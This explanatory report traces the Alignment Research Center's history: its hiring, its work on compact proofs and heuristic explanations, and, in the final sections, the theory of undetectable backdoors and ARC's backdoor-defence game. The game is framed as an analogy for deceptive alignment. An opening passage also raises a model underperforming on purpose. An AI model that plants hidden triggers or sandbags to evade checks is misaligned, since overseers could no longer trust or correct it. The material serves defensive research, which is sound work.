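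Matolcsi could not see how $T$ would help find it. Suppose $T$ plays chess by examining every possible continuation, which takes exponential time, and $U$ is a fast network that usually picks the same move. $U$ may contain nothing that corresponds to any part of $T$'s search, so comparing the two doesn't reveal when $U$ plays badly on purpose. If the models can also search the internet or consult people, an explanation of why they agree has to include facts about the outside world. He concluded that developers would have to solve the general problem with or without a detector.

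The ARC staff member conceded part of this. After discussing it with others, they agreed that any realistic application has to deal with facts that a model has simply learned from data. The only possible exception they found was LPE with a mathematically defined distribution and catastrophe, which they did not find especially compelling.

A 2026 comment on Matolcsi's first post gives a different answer. Its writer mentions being "back at ARC" and is presumably Christiano, who announced his return in *Returning to ARC*. ARC now hopes to build one explanation of the whole model during training, about as large as the model, and no longer expects to choose which behaviours to explain. An estimator could use this explanation to answer typical questions about the model. A detector would then no longer have to direct the search for explanations. The writer calls the new answers bolder and easier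 to prove wrong. In Winer's account, the 2026 plan still calls for a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs, but the function may be slow and impractical.

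## How ARC recruited, and who came (2022–2026)

ARC has worked on these plans with very few people. It had two researchers in early 2022 and five in September 2026. It paused hiring in January 2024 and again in April 2025. Over those years ARC also narrowed its search from anyone who liked proposing algorithms and finding counterexamples to people trained in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science.

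### The rounds of 2022 and 2023

The first hiring round took place at about the same time as the ELK contest. In *ARC is hiring!* (2022), the Alignment Research Center offered to hire one or two people to join Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. Applicants didn't need a research background in any field. ARC mainly wanted people who were excited by the ELK report and wanted to do similar work. It thought experience designing algorithms, proving theorems or formalizing concepts would help, as would having thought a lot about alignment. It also valued broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, because its researchers often took test cases from those fields.

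Candidates had a two-hour remote interview and then spent a day at the office, and ARC preferred a longer trial where possible. Full-time researchers would earn $150,000 to $400,000 a year and interns $15,000 a month.

By mid-2023 ARC had spent more than a year on heuristic arguments. It said in *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* that it had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and now had more need of people with a strong theoretical background. They could come from mathematics, physics or computer science and didn't need to have worked on alignment.

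ARC suggested that applicants look at some of its problems, including matrix completion problems that were pure mathematics, though it warned that these were unusually difficult, self-contained and well-posed. An essay on finding "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid in Conway's Game of Life, was much less formal. ARC said that a lot of its research fell somewhere in between, such as fixing the faults in cumulant propagation, which included negative estimates for squares, so a mathematician drawn by the matrix problems could expect to spend much of the job on questions that nobody had yet stated precisely.

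ARC also aimed its selection process at theorists. The process began with a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, followed by a short phone call and a day on site. Most of the successful candidates would then come as visiting researchers for one to three months, and ARC expected to offer full-time jobs to about half of them. Only people with a clear research record were likely to get a permanent job straight away. The salary range had not changed.

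When ARC paused hiring in January 2024, it expected to reopen in the second half of the year. The Alignment Research Center's *Researcher (expression of interest)* describes the hiring process around the next pause, in April 2025. By then ARC had published its first experiments on language models and added a second hiring stream, for people with some theory and some practical experience of machine learning. It was still working out how to test applicants in that stream. It expected to keep a slightly smaller share of its visitors than before, between a third and a half.

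On an undated hiring page, ARC no longer separates the two streams. It describes machine-learning experience as a plus but not a requirement, and says most successful candidates have a strong theoretical background. Visits usually last ten weeks and can start at any time of year. Most of the team first came as visitors.

### Problems with a pass mark

In late 2025, ARC advertised for researchers in the post that introduced the matching sampling principle. ARC's *Competing with sampling* stated several problems in a form a theorist could start on without knowing anything about AI.

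One of them concerns random directions in $n$-dimensional space. The algorithm receives $k$ random vectors and has to estimate what share of all directions lie within 90 degrees of every one of them. With two vectors in a plane at an angle of $\varphi$ degrees, the share is

$$\frac{180-\varphi}{360}.$$

Two vectors 60 degrees apart therefore give one third, whereas treating the two conditions as independent would give one quarter. With many vectors in many dimensions there is no such simple formula.

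Sampling gives an approximate answer. Checking one random direction against $k$ vectors takes about $kn$ steps, so checking $N$ directions takes about $Nkn$. ARC wanted an algorithm that takes no longer than this, up to a constant factor, and has a smaller expected squared error than the sample average. The algorithm also had to be mechanistic, a requirement ARC could explain only informally.

ARC had already solved this problem when it published the post, but it listed harder versions that were still open. In one, the vectors come from a distribution that favours some directions over others, and in another, a learning algorithm chooses them. In 2023, ARC had warned applicants that the matrix completion problems, which were just as precise, were unusual. Now it was presenting problems this precise as the main line of its research.

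MATS, a ten-week fellowship for people entering AI safety research, gave ARC another way to find researchers. ARC's researchers mentor fellows, who work at its office in Berkeley. According to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, fellows needed "mathematical maturity" and the background of a strong undergraduate mathematics major at a top-20 university. They also had to be able to do productive research without formal problem statements, because ARC's researchers spent much of their time looking for the right way to formalize a problem. A background in theoretical computer science, physics or machine-learning theory was preferred but not essential.

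A later version from MATS, which lists Christiano as ARC's executive director, accepts a background in physics or computer science as well as mathematics. The ability to work without formal problem statements is now preferred but not required, while fellows must be good at communicating about technical topics and interested in ARC's wider agenda. Most projects involve developing estimation algorithms or finding counterexamples to proposed ones. These changes are consistent with ARC having more well-defined problems to hand out, though it may also have wanted more applicants. In its general description of the theory track, MATS still asks for people willing to work on problems where finding the right formalization is part of the job.

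Both versions ask for people who might join ARC full-time by September 2027, so ARC also uses the fellowship to look for staff.

In August 2026 ARC began recruiting for two non-research jobs. Christiano, who had just returned as executive director, wanted a chief of staff to run hiring, manage operations and take on other work such as funding and communication. He also wanted an automation lead, because language models could increasingly do parts of ARC's technical work. The automation lead would build tools for the researchers, get them access to models and computing power, and make sure ARC automated its own work as quickly as possible. On its undated hiring page, ARC had invited automation engineers to express interest, but it had no definite plan to hire any.

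Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed an automation lead job in Berkeley that month, at $200,000 to $600,000 a year. The duties included building systems that help AI models with difficult mathematical research and testing new models as they came out. The listing's AI-generated description does not name the employer, but the title, location and duties match ARC's post. If it is the same job, the maximum salary was 50% higher than the $400,000 at the top of ARC's earlier range for researchers.

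### The people who came

Christiano has a doctorate in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule learned from examples will work on new ones. Several people who joined him came from nearby parts of computer science. Eric Neyman interned at ARC in 2022 and co-wrote *Formalizing the presumption of independence* that year. According to his own page, he did his PhD at Columbia under Tim Roughgarden, with a thesis on reasoning about uncertainty when information, communication and computation are limited. He had also written about combining the judgements of several experts, which resembles the problem of how an estimator should combine several arguments. He later joined ARC as a researcher and wrote *Competing with sampling*.

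Victor Lecomte worked on computational complexity and other areas of theoretical computer science during his PhD at Stanford, and then moved into AI safety.

Jacob Hilton earned his doctorate at the University of Leeds in set theory, a branch of pure mathematics that studies infinite collections. He then worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback, on how models improve with scale, and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. He won prizes in the ELK contest and was one of ARC's three permanent researchers by mid-2023. He was executive director before Christiano returned and is now vice-president of research.

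George Robinson was a doctoral student in algebraic number theory at Oxford and worked for ARC from London. MATS now describes him as an independent researcher who wants to lead a group in London working on the same agenda.

Wilson Wu came from interpretability. He had worked on compact proofs, which are short formal proofs about how well a network performs, and on singular learning theory, which applies algebraic geometry to how networks learn. A different Wu, Gabriel, ran the rare-output experiments with Hilton. Gabriel was an ARC intern whose undergraduate thesis was about a family of mechanistic estimators that work through a network layer by layer.

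Michael Winer, a statistical physicist, began working with ARC while a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Statistical physicists predict the overall behaviour of systems with very many simple parts, such as the atoms in a magnet, and a wide network with random weights is another such system.

Winer also brought in another physicist, for a two-week visit to Berkeley. According to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, the two talked at a workshop on AI and physics in New York. Winer later gave a talk at Yale about his work with ARC, and over dinner he suggested the visit. ARC gave the visitor small research projects suited to a background in statistical physics.

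The Alignment Research Center's staff page of 20 September 2026 lists five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Winer. Each trained or previously worked in a different field. ARC looked beyond computer scientists from early on. Hilton was already there when it had three permanent researchers, and it was asking for physicists as early as 2023. The problems about random networks gave physicists something specific to work on.

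In early 2022, ARC hoped to grow significantly over the next few years. It had three permanent researchers in 2023 and four in 2025, along with up to three temporary ones at a time. These figures leave out some of the people involved. In one post, ARC credits work by its researchers, visitors and collaborators, and names Zihao Chen, Jacob Stavrianos, Jiawei Li and Michael Sklar as well as Robinson and David Matolcsi.

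ARC grew slowly partly because people left. Matolcsi left in January 2025. Xu, one of the two original researchers, is not on the September 2026 list. Neyman is not on it either, although his own page still describes him as a researcher at ARC. Christiano left for the US government and came back. In August 2026 he expected ARC to grow rapidly over the next few months and planned another round of researcher hiring.

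### What a theorist would gain and give up

ARC offered theorists interesting problems whose solutions might help make AI safe. It also paid well. Even the bottom of its salary range is well above what most postdoctoral researchers in the United States earn. ARC compared much of the work to academic research in pure mathematics or theoretical computer science, and its researchers still published in academic venues, with one paper at ITCS, a theoretical computer science conference, and another at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. A short visit therefore didn't have to end an academic career, and Winer kept his post at Princeton while working with ARC.

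Joining for longer was riskier. At the rates ARC gave in 2025, at least half of its visitors would not receive a full-time offer, and hiring was closed in early 2024 and in the spring of 2025. Anyone who stayed would have only a few colleagues who knew the problems well. ARC's researchers had few theorems to build on and sometimes had to decide what counted as a solution, whereas a young researcher in an established field can build on known theorems and expect other specialists to recognize a good result.

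The goal could also change, as it did when ARC went from seeking a general estimator to trying to match sampling. Some methods, including cumulant propagation, carried over, but a researcher who had specialized in the old question would have had to explain to an academic hiring committee why ARC had moved on.

Researchers had considerable freedom within the agenda. In 2023 they worked mostly on their own, checked in with an adviser about twice a week, and discussed research priorities at a weekly group meeting. Because the team was small, ARC wanted new members to help shape its direction. The agenda still limits which questions researchers pursue. MATS fellows, for example, choose projects with a mentor, based partly on ARC's goals.

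Since 2025, theorists have had less need to leave a university to work on ARC's clearest problems. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer says the search for new estimators is easy to divide among academics, who can each work on a type of function they already understand. One might extend ARC's methods to transformers, while another looks at Turing machines or a problem from condensed matter physics. He says ARC still learns something important each time it finds an estimator for a new architecture.

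He thinks other parts of the agenda are not yet ready to share in this way. To analyse a model used by the public, ARC would need to handle inputs whose distribution nobody can write down, and he says this work currently requires too much background for outsiders. Deciding what to align a model to requires a good understanding of both ARC's methods and the wider field of alignment, and Winer says few people have both.

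## Between formal verification and interpretability (2024)

In June 2024 ARC described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network to find out what algorithm its weights carry out, and usually describe it in words and diagrams. Formal verification means proving that a program meets a specification. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes using mathematical explanations instead of natural-language ones to verify that a network will not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. ARC did not expect these explanations to be proofs, because it considered provable guarantees unworkable for large networks.

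ARC based this judgement partly on a project it had funded. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how accurate some very small transformers are. They credit ARC's funding with making the project possible and thank Paul Christiano for supporting it initially and giving research advice throughout.

### What a proof would deliver

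The theorems in the paper have the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\big[f(l, M(t))\big]\ \ge\ b,$$

where $t$ is an input, $l$ the correct answer, and $f$ a score that is 1 if the model $M$ is right and 0 otherwise. If all inputs are equally likely and $b$ is 0.95, the model is right on at least 95 per cent of them. This figure can't be the result of a lucky sample. But it leaves open what the model does on the other 5 per cent, so a proof that ruled out a one-in-a-million failure would need a far tighter bound.

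Each proof has two parts. One is a general argument that a program $C$, given any model's weights, returns a number no higher than that model's true score. The other is a record of running $C$ on the particular model. The general argument is short compared with the weights, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of steps $C$ takes.

The simplest useful $C$ runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for this. At the other extreme, $C$ can return 0 without looking at the weights. That bound is valid for every model but worthless ("vacuous"). Gross and colleagues wanted to know how much an understanding of a network would help them find a $C$ between these extremes.

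### The largest of four numbers

They trained 151 transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all, and the models were right on 99.92 per cent of them on average.

Each model has one layer with a single attention head, a component that gives every input number a weight and passes on a weighted mixture of them. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. Given 50, 45, 20 and 3, the head puts about 480 times as much weight on the 50 as on the 45. It then copies the number it weights most heavily, so the model outputs 50.

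This understanding allows shorter proofs. Gross and colleagues showed that if a model is right on certain simple inputs, each containing at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied inputs built from them. Checking the simple inputs and reusing intermediate results took about four million times less computation than checking every input, and still proved that the model was at least 95.3 per cent accurate.

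Proofs shorter than this have to bound parts of the network separately, so they can guarantee much less accuracy than the network has. Suppose a total is $f(y)+g(y)$, where $f$ is 0 and $g$ is 10 when $y=1$, and $f$ is 10 and $g$ is 0 when $y=2$. The total is always 10, but adding the lowest value of each part guarantees only $0+0=0$, because it uses $y=1$ for $f$ and $y=2$ for $g$. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the part of $g$ that depends mainly on $y$ into $f$ before taking the minimum. In one of their proofs, this raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

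| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Check every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check the simple inputs | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Bound parts separately, with regrouping | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Bound parts separately, without regrouping | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Also approximate one component and bound its error crudely | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

The researchers tried 102 proof strategies. Among strategies of the same length that relied on a simplified description of the attention head, the bounds tended to be tighter for models that fitted the description better. This suggests that a proof can both certify a model and test an explanation of it. However, the researchers had worked out how the models operate before writing the proofs, and they acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

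### Small errors that multiply

The attention weights come from multiplying four matrices. Nearly all of the product is a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more weight. The strongest component is about 620 times the size of the next, so replacing the product with this pattern causes little error. But computing the full product is one of the steps that require too much computation for a short proof.

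The obvious way to avoid it is to simplify each matrix separately. Each simplification leaves a small error, which then passes through the other matrices. Unless the prover knows how these errors combine, they have to assume the worst case. In slides for a talk by the same team, Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), the exact error is about 1.8, measured as the largest difference between two entries in a row. Bounding part of the product separately gives 5.7, and bounding the matrices one after another gives 97. An error bound that large makes the accuracy bound vacuous.

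A larger network has many more errors to allow for. Suppose 10,000 small errors, each 0.001 in size, add up to affect an output. The total is typically about 0.1 if their signs are unrelated, because they mostly cancel, but it would be 10 if they all had the same sign. A prover who can't rule that out has to allow for 10, and may have to do the same at the next layer. Someone making a heuristic argument can presume that the signs are unrelated and use 0.1 until someone finds a reason to think otherwise.

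Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short, human-readable explanation exists for why such errors don't build up. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees for the typical case. Their evidence comes from one-layer networks and the bounding methods they tried, so it doesn't show that compact proofs about large networks are impossible.

### Proofs as tests of explanations

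Other researchers used compact proofs to compare two rival explanations that earlier researchers had given for the same networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. The lead author, Wilson Wu, later joined ARC.

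They build an idealized network that follows the proposed explanation exactly. They then calculate how far it scores the right answer above any wrong one, and how much that gap could differ in the real network. If the gap is 5 points in the idealized network and can differ by at most 3 in the real one, the real network must also be right. If it could differ by 7, the calculation doesn't show whether the real network is right. The idealized network is so symmetrical that running it once is enough to determine its accuracy on every input.

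For 45 of the 100 networks, the new explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. For roughly half, the guarantee was 0 per cent. Many of these networks departed from the explanation in ways the researchers could identify, so the failed proofs exposed gaps in their understanding. One of the older explanations gave a vacuous bound for every network. Wu and colleagues warn that this isn't strong evidence against that explanation, because it contains some correct observations and there might be a better way to turn it into a proof.

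Cancelling errors were also a problem in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which studied networks that add numbers modulo 59, where counting restarts at 0 after 58. Yip and colleagues explained one layer as estimating the area under a curve by adding up one rectangle per neuron. They could bound the error for all inputs at once in time proportional to the number of neurons. In the model they studied most closely, the proven bounds on the relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70, while the actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05.

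The bound adds up errors that partly cancel. Where rectangles overlap, the sum counts too much area, and nearby gaps offset some of the excess. Yip and colleagues did not know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently, so they left it out.

Researchers remained interested in compact proofs as a measure of understanding. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for testing any causal explanation of a network's internal workings, because they score both the explanation's accuracy and its simplicity. This use doesn't require proofs to scale to the models people want to make safe.

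### Assuming that structure is absent

ARC objects to proof because it is hard to prove a lack of structure. The digits of π look random, so a tenth of them should be 0s, but nobody has proved it. The same goes for many claims about cryptographic hash functions or gas spreading through a room. Hilton cites the mathematician John Conway's word "probvious" for statements that have a convincing heuristic argument but may have no proof.

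Interpretability researchers already reason heuristically. If they find that one neuron in an image model detects curves and passes its signal to a later curve detector, they usually conclude that the first neuron helps the second detect curves. To prove this, they would also have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal, but a heuristic explanation lets them assume that none does until someone points one out.

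ARC tested a heuristic explanation on the same kind of model that the compact-proofs paper studied. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) estimated how much probability a transformer assigns to the right answer when picking the largest of ten different numbers, a task with more than $10^{17}$ possible inputs. He tracked the distribution of each internal value by dividing it into ten equally likely groups and keeping each group's average.

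To combine two values, his method assumes they are independent. Suppose it used two groups for each value instead of ten, with averages of 1 and 3 for one value and 0 and 10 for the other. The possible sums are 1, 3, 11 and 13. The method groups the lower two and the upper two, then carries their averages, 2 and 12, forward to the next step.

The estimate took about three seconds and came to 0.99992, while the true figure was 0.99990. Wu then added random noise to the weights to make less accurate models, and the estimates for these were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Most of the short proofs were much further off, but the comparison is loose because they concerned four numbers and counted right answers. Unlike a valid lower bound, the estimate can also overstate a model's performance.

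### Surprise accounting

A good estimate may still come from a poor explanation, for instance one with so many adjustable details that it could fit anything. ARC therefore proposed to score explanations by

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

Surprise is measured in bits. An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit. The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation includes but doesn't explain, and the second measures how unlikely the facts still are given those coincidences. These correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but the two terms can be added because both are in bits.

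ARC's example is a Boolean circuit with eight inputs, which feed both a top half and a bottom half. Each half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates with NOT gates scattered through it, and a final OR gate joins the two. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all $2^8=256$ possible input combinations.

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could equally well be TRUE or FALSE, so each carries one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits. A table listing every output would remove the surprise, but the table itself would take 256 bits, so the total would be the same.

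A partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR. Random inputs make an OR gate output TRUE three quarters of the time. Noticing that the gate is an OR and not an AND costs 1 bit, so the total is

$$1+256\log_2\frac{1}{0.75}\approx107.25.$$

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. The bottom half has the same tree shape as the top, so each connection in one half has a partner in the other. In each of the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate. In each of the seven later pairs, either both connections have one or neither does. This adds another 15 bits, one for each pair.

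At the inputs, the pattern makes partners exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. If the AND and OR gates are random, two partner gates are of different types half the time, which preserves the opposition, and of the same type half the time, which removes it. The correlation therefore halves at each of the three layers and reaches −0.125 at the final gate. The chance of TRUE rises slightly, to $0.75+0.25\times0.125=0.78125$, and the total becomes

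$$16+256\log_2\frac{1}{0.78125}\approx107.17.$$

The extra detail has saved barely more bits than it added. But the AND and OR gates also follow a pattern, with an OR in the bottom half wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. Since NOT ($a$ AND $b$) is the same as (NOT $a$) OR (NOT $b$), the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top, so one of the two must be TRUE. Accounting for the seven pairs of gates takes 7 more bits, and no surprise remains in the outputs.

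| Explanation | Bits in explanation | Bits left in outputs | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is a proof, but an explanation doesn't have to be a proof to be scored. For a cryptographic hash function, the best available explanation may be that its outputs look random.

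Nobody would normally know beforehand that a large model always behaves well, but a developer could find the best explanation for its behaviour on a sample and use it to estimate its behaviour on other inputs. For the circuit, the 23-bit explanation is probably also the best one for the weaker fact that 99 per cent of outputs are TRUE, and it shows that the remaining 1 per cent are TRUE as well.

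The bit counts depend on what else the circuit might have been. Noticing an OR gate takes 1 bit if the only alternative is AND, but 4 bits if the gate could have been any of the sixteen two-input gates. ARC had no principled way to choose the alternatives, and its later overview still called surprise accounting an informal framework with many missing details. Gabriel Wu hadn't done the accounting for his transformer estimate, but he strongly suspected that its surprise would exceed the budget, which is roughly the number of parameters in the model. ARC's later post *AlgZoo* also compares estimates with sampling.

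### Giving up the guarantee

A heuristic estimate carries no guarantee, since an overlooked connection can overturn it. ARC accepts this because it thinks nobody will obtain a useful proof for a large network. It hopes that a thorough enough search for structure will make the conclusions robust.

The case for guarantees is strongest when nobody can trust the source of the explanation. Wu and colleagues require their checking program to return a valid lower bound whatever explanation it receives, so a false or misleading explanation can make the bound looser but never too high. A heuristic estimator has no such protection against cherry-picked arguments. The compact-proofs team hoped that AI systems would eventually find explanations automatically, and proofs would let people rely on those explanations without trusting the AI.

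Wu and colleagues go further, arguing that any rigorous understanding of a network should yield a guarantee about its performance. ARC would disagree, since understanding why errors usually cancel does not prove that they always do. Not all supporters of formal methods expect proofs to be enough, either. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification as one approach among several but thinks many papers substantially overclaim. The compact-proofs team itself lists heuristic arguments as one possible way to deal with noise.

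ARC planned to start with a general-purpose explanation with adjustable parameters and tune them by gradient descent, the same method used to train the network, to minimize the total surprise. It expected to have to do this during the network's training, so that the explanation could account for how training had shaped the weights, including any backdoors.

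## Backdoors and obfuscation as limits on explanation (2022–2026)

A developer who has only a neural network's weights may have no way to find out how it works. Cryptographers believe they can write programs whose workings no efficient algorithm can recover, and a neural network can imitate any such program. The program still has an explanation, since its author knows how it works. Such programs therefore do not contradict the no-coincidence principle, which is only the claim that explanations exist.

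### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key, which lets it slightly alter any application so that the classifier approves it. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy on ordinary applications, but it can't learn from those tests how the classifier treats altered ones.

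A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one. A black-box tester can only run the classifier, while a white-box tester can also read its weights.

Their black-box theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, a malicious trainer can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in a classifier produced by any training method. Without the key, nobody can find even one input on which the tampered classifier differs from the original, even by reading the weights, although the weights may reveal that a backdoor exists.

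The white-box theorems are stronger but cover only certain networks with one hidden layer of random features. No efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor in these networks, even when given all the weights and the training data. One theorem assumes that problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. The other assumes that it is hard to find a faint, sparse pattern in noisy data. The malicious company can run the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and needs to tamper only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

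Undetectable backdoors limit what any algorithm for finding explanations can do. If an efficient algorithm could take a backdoored network's weights and data and return an explanation that exposed the backdoor, it could also solve problems that cryptographers assume are hard. Tests of robustness have the same limit. Suppose a training method always produced classifiers that small changes to the input could not fool. Someone who could plant an undetectable backdoor in that method's output could make a classifier that looked just as robust but that a small change to any input would fool.

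Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the backdoor can survive if the bank trains the classifier a little more. Anyone can rebuild a network, with one extra layer and about the same size, so that it computes the same function and gradient descent leaves it unchanged. They leave open whether the white-box backdoors could also survive further training.

According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), researchers in 2024 extended white-box undetectability to a class of neural networks and language models, under stronger assumptions. The 2024 work uses indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which scrambles a program while preserving its behaviour. If two programs of equal size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. Cryptographers have good reasons to believe iO exists, but the known constructions are far too slow for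 practical use.

### A game with a random trigger

A developer who cannot find a backdoor in the weights may still be able to notice when an input triggers it. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls this dynamic detection, as opposed to static detection, which examines the model without any particular input. Mechanistic anomaly detection is also dynamic.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study dynamic detection as a game. Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of functions that take $n$ bits and output 0 or 1, such as all circuits up to a certain size.

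1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution $D$ over inputs and an original function $f$ in $\mathcal F$.
2. The trigger $x^*$ is a random draw from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ in $\mathcal F$ that satisfies
$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[f^*(x)\ne f(x)]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\ne f(x^*).$$
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and run it on samples from $D$, and must say which case it is.

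The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if a single defender strategy wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

An attacker who could choose the trigger would generally be impossible to beat, because it could take any two functions that nearly always agree and pick an input on which they differ, and the defender would have no way to tell which function was the original. The attacker could also win if it saw a randomly drawn trigger before choosing $f$. Suppose each function in the class has a password, and outputs 1 on that string and 0 on all others. An attacker who has seen $x^*$ could make it the password of $f$ and give $f^*$ a different, random password, which would remove a backdoor instead of inserting one. The defender would then receive a function with a random password and an unrelated input,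 whether it was given $f$ or $f^*$. To prevent this, the rules require the attacker to choose $f$ before the trigger is drawn.

### Defence with unlimited computation

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of the class of functions. This is the largest number $d$ for which functions in the class can label some set of $d$ inputs in all $2^d$ possible ways. For example, functions that output 1 when a number is at or above some threshold have a VC dimension of 1. They can label a single number either way, but given two numbers, they can't label the smaller one 1 and the larger one 0. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights.

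Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta(d\varepsilon)$ means $d\varepsilon$ up to a constant factor. When $d\varepsilon$ is small, their proof puts the best winning probability between $1-15d\varepsilon$ and $1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon$. If $d$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5 per cent of games, and no strategy can win more than about 99.95 per cent.

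The proof that no strategy does better uses $d$ inputs that the class can label in every way. The attacker gives $d-1$ of them probability $\varepsilon$ each and puts the remaining probability on the last one. The attacker then labels the $d-1$ inputs at random to get $f$. If the trigger is one of these, the attacker flips only its label. The labels are still random after the flip, so the defender can only guess. The trigger is one of these inputs with probability $(d-1)\varepsilon$, and the defender loses half of those games.

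The defender predicts the function's answer on the given input from its behaviour on other inputs. To do this, the defender runs the function on about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, or 200,000 in the example, and gives the results to a learning algorithm, which predicts the answer. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, the defender declares that the function has a backdoor.

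With $m-1$ samples, the learning algorithm is wrong about a random input with probability at most $d/m$, which is about 0.5 per cent here. If the function is clean, the majority is therefore wrong with probability at most $2d/m$. If it is backdoored, a vote can go wrong in two ways:

- The samples may include an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree. This has at most a one-in-five chance of affecting any given vote. The samples are independent, so with enough votes it almost never affects as many as a quarter of them.
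- The algorithm may predict $f(x^*)$ wrongly even from correct labels. The chance that this spoils a quarter of the votes is at most $4d/m$. This bound holds because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose it would look for an input that the algorithm gets wrong.

Averaging the clean and backdoored cases gives a failure rate of about $3d/m$, which is less than $15d\varepsilon$. ARC calls this strategy "distillation plus ensembling". When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, any backdoored function must be unusual for its class, and the defender recovers a more typical function that behaves almost the same.

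The paper also gives a defence that does not learn the function again from samples. The defender draws a random function $h$ from the class, with probability proportional to

$$P(h)\,e^{-m\,|h-f'|},$$

where $f'$ is the function it received, $|h-f'|$ is the share of inputs on which the two disagree, and $P$ is a prior over the class. It declares a backdoor if $h$ and $f'$ disagree on the given input. Replacing $f$ with $f^*$ changes the probability of drawing any particular $h$ by a factor of at most $e^{2m\varepsilon}$, so the attacker has little influence over the draw. With a suitable prior, the guarantee is weaker than the voting strategy's only by a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues found this approach more promising for real models, because a developer might approximate the draw by making small random changes to the weights.

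### Defence in polynomial time

The learning algorithm in the proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if, for some polynomial $p$, a polynomial-time strategy works whenever $\varepsilon < 1/p(n, 1/\delta)$.

Computer scientists have a similar standard for learning, called efficient PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. A class meets it if a polynomial-time algorithm can take labelled examples of any function in the class, drawn from any distribution, and with high probability produce a rule that is nearly always right. Every class that meets this standard is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm in the voting strategy.

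The converse is false, at least in a model where every program can consult a shared source of random answers. A class of $2^n$ functions whose outputs are all random is a counterexample. No efficient learner can predict these functions from examples, but any two disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore cannot find an $f^*$ close enough to $f$, and the defender wins by always answering that the function is clean.

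This makes defence trivial, so Christiano and colleagues also let each function have one exception, listed in its description. The attacker can now always insert a backdoor, but the defender can check whether the input is the listed exception. This class of functions is still too hard to learn. They conjecture that functions built from ordinary cryptography could replace the shared random source, but their example remains artificial.

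If iO and one-way functions exist, the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. The attacker can change a circuit's output on the trigger alone, out of $2^n$ possible inputs, and no polynomial-time defender will do noticeably better than guessing, even given the full circuit and the trigger. The VC dimension of this class is only polynomial in $n$, so a defender with unlimited time could use the same information to win almost every game.

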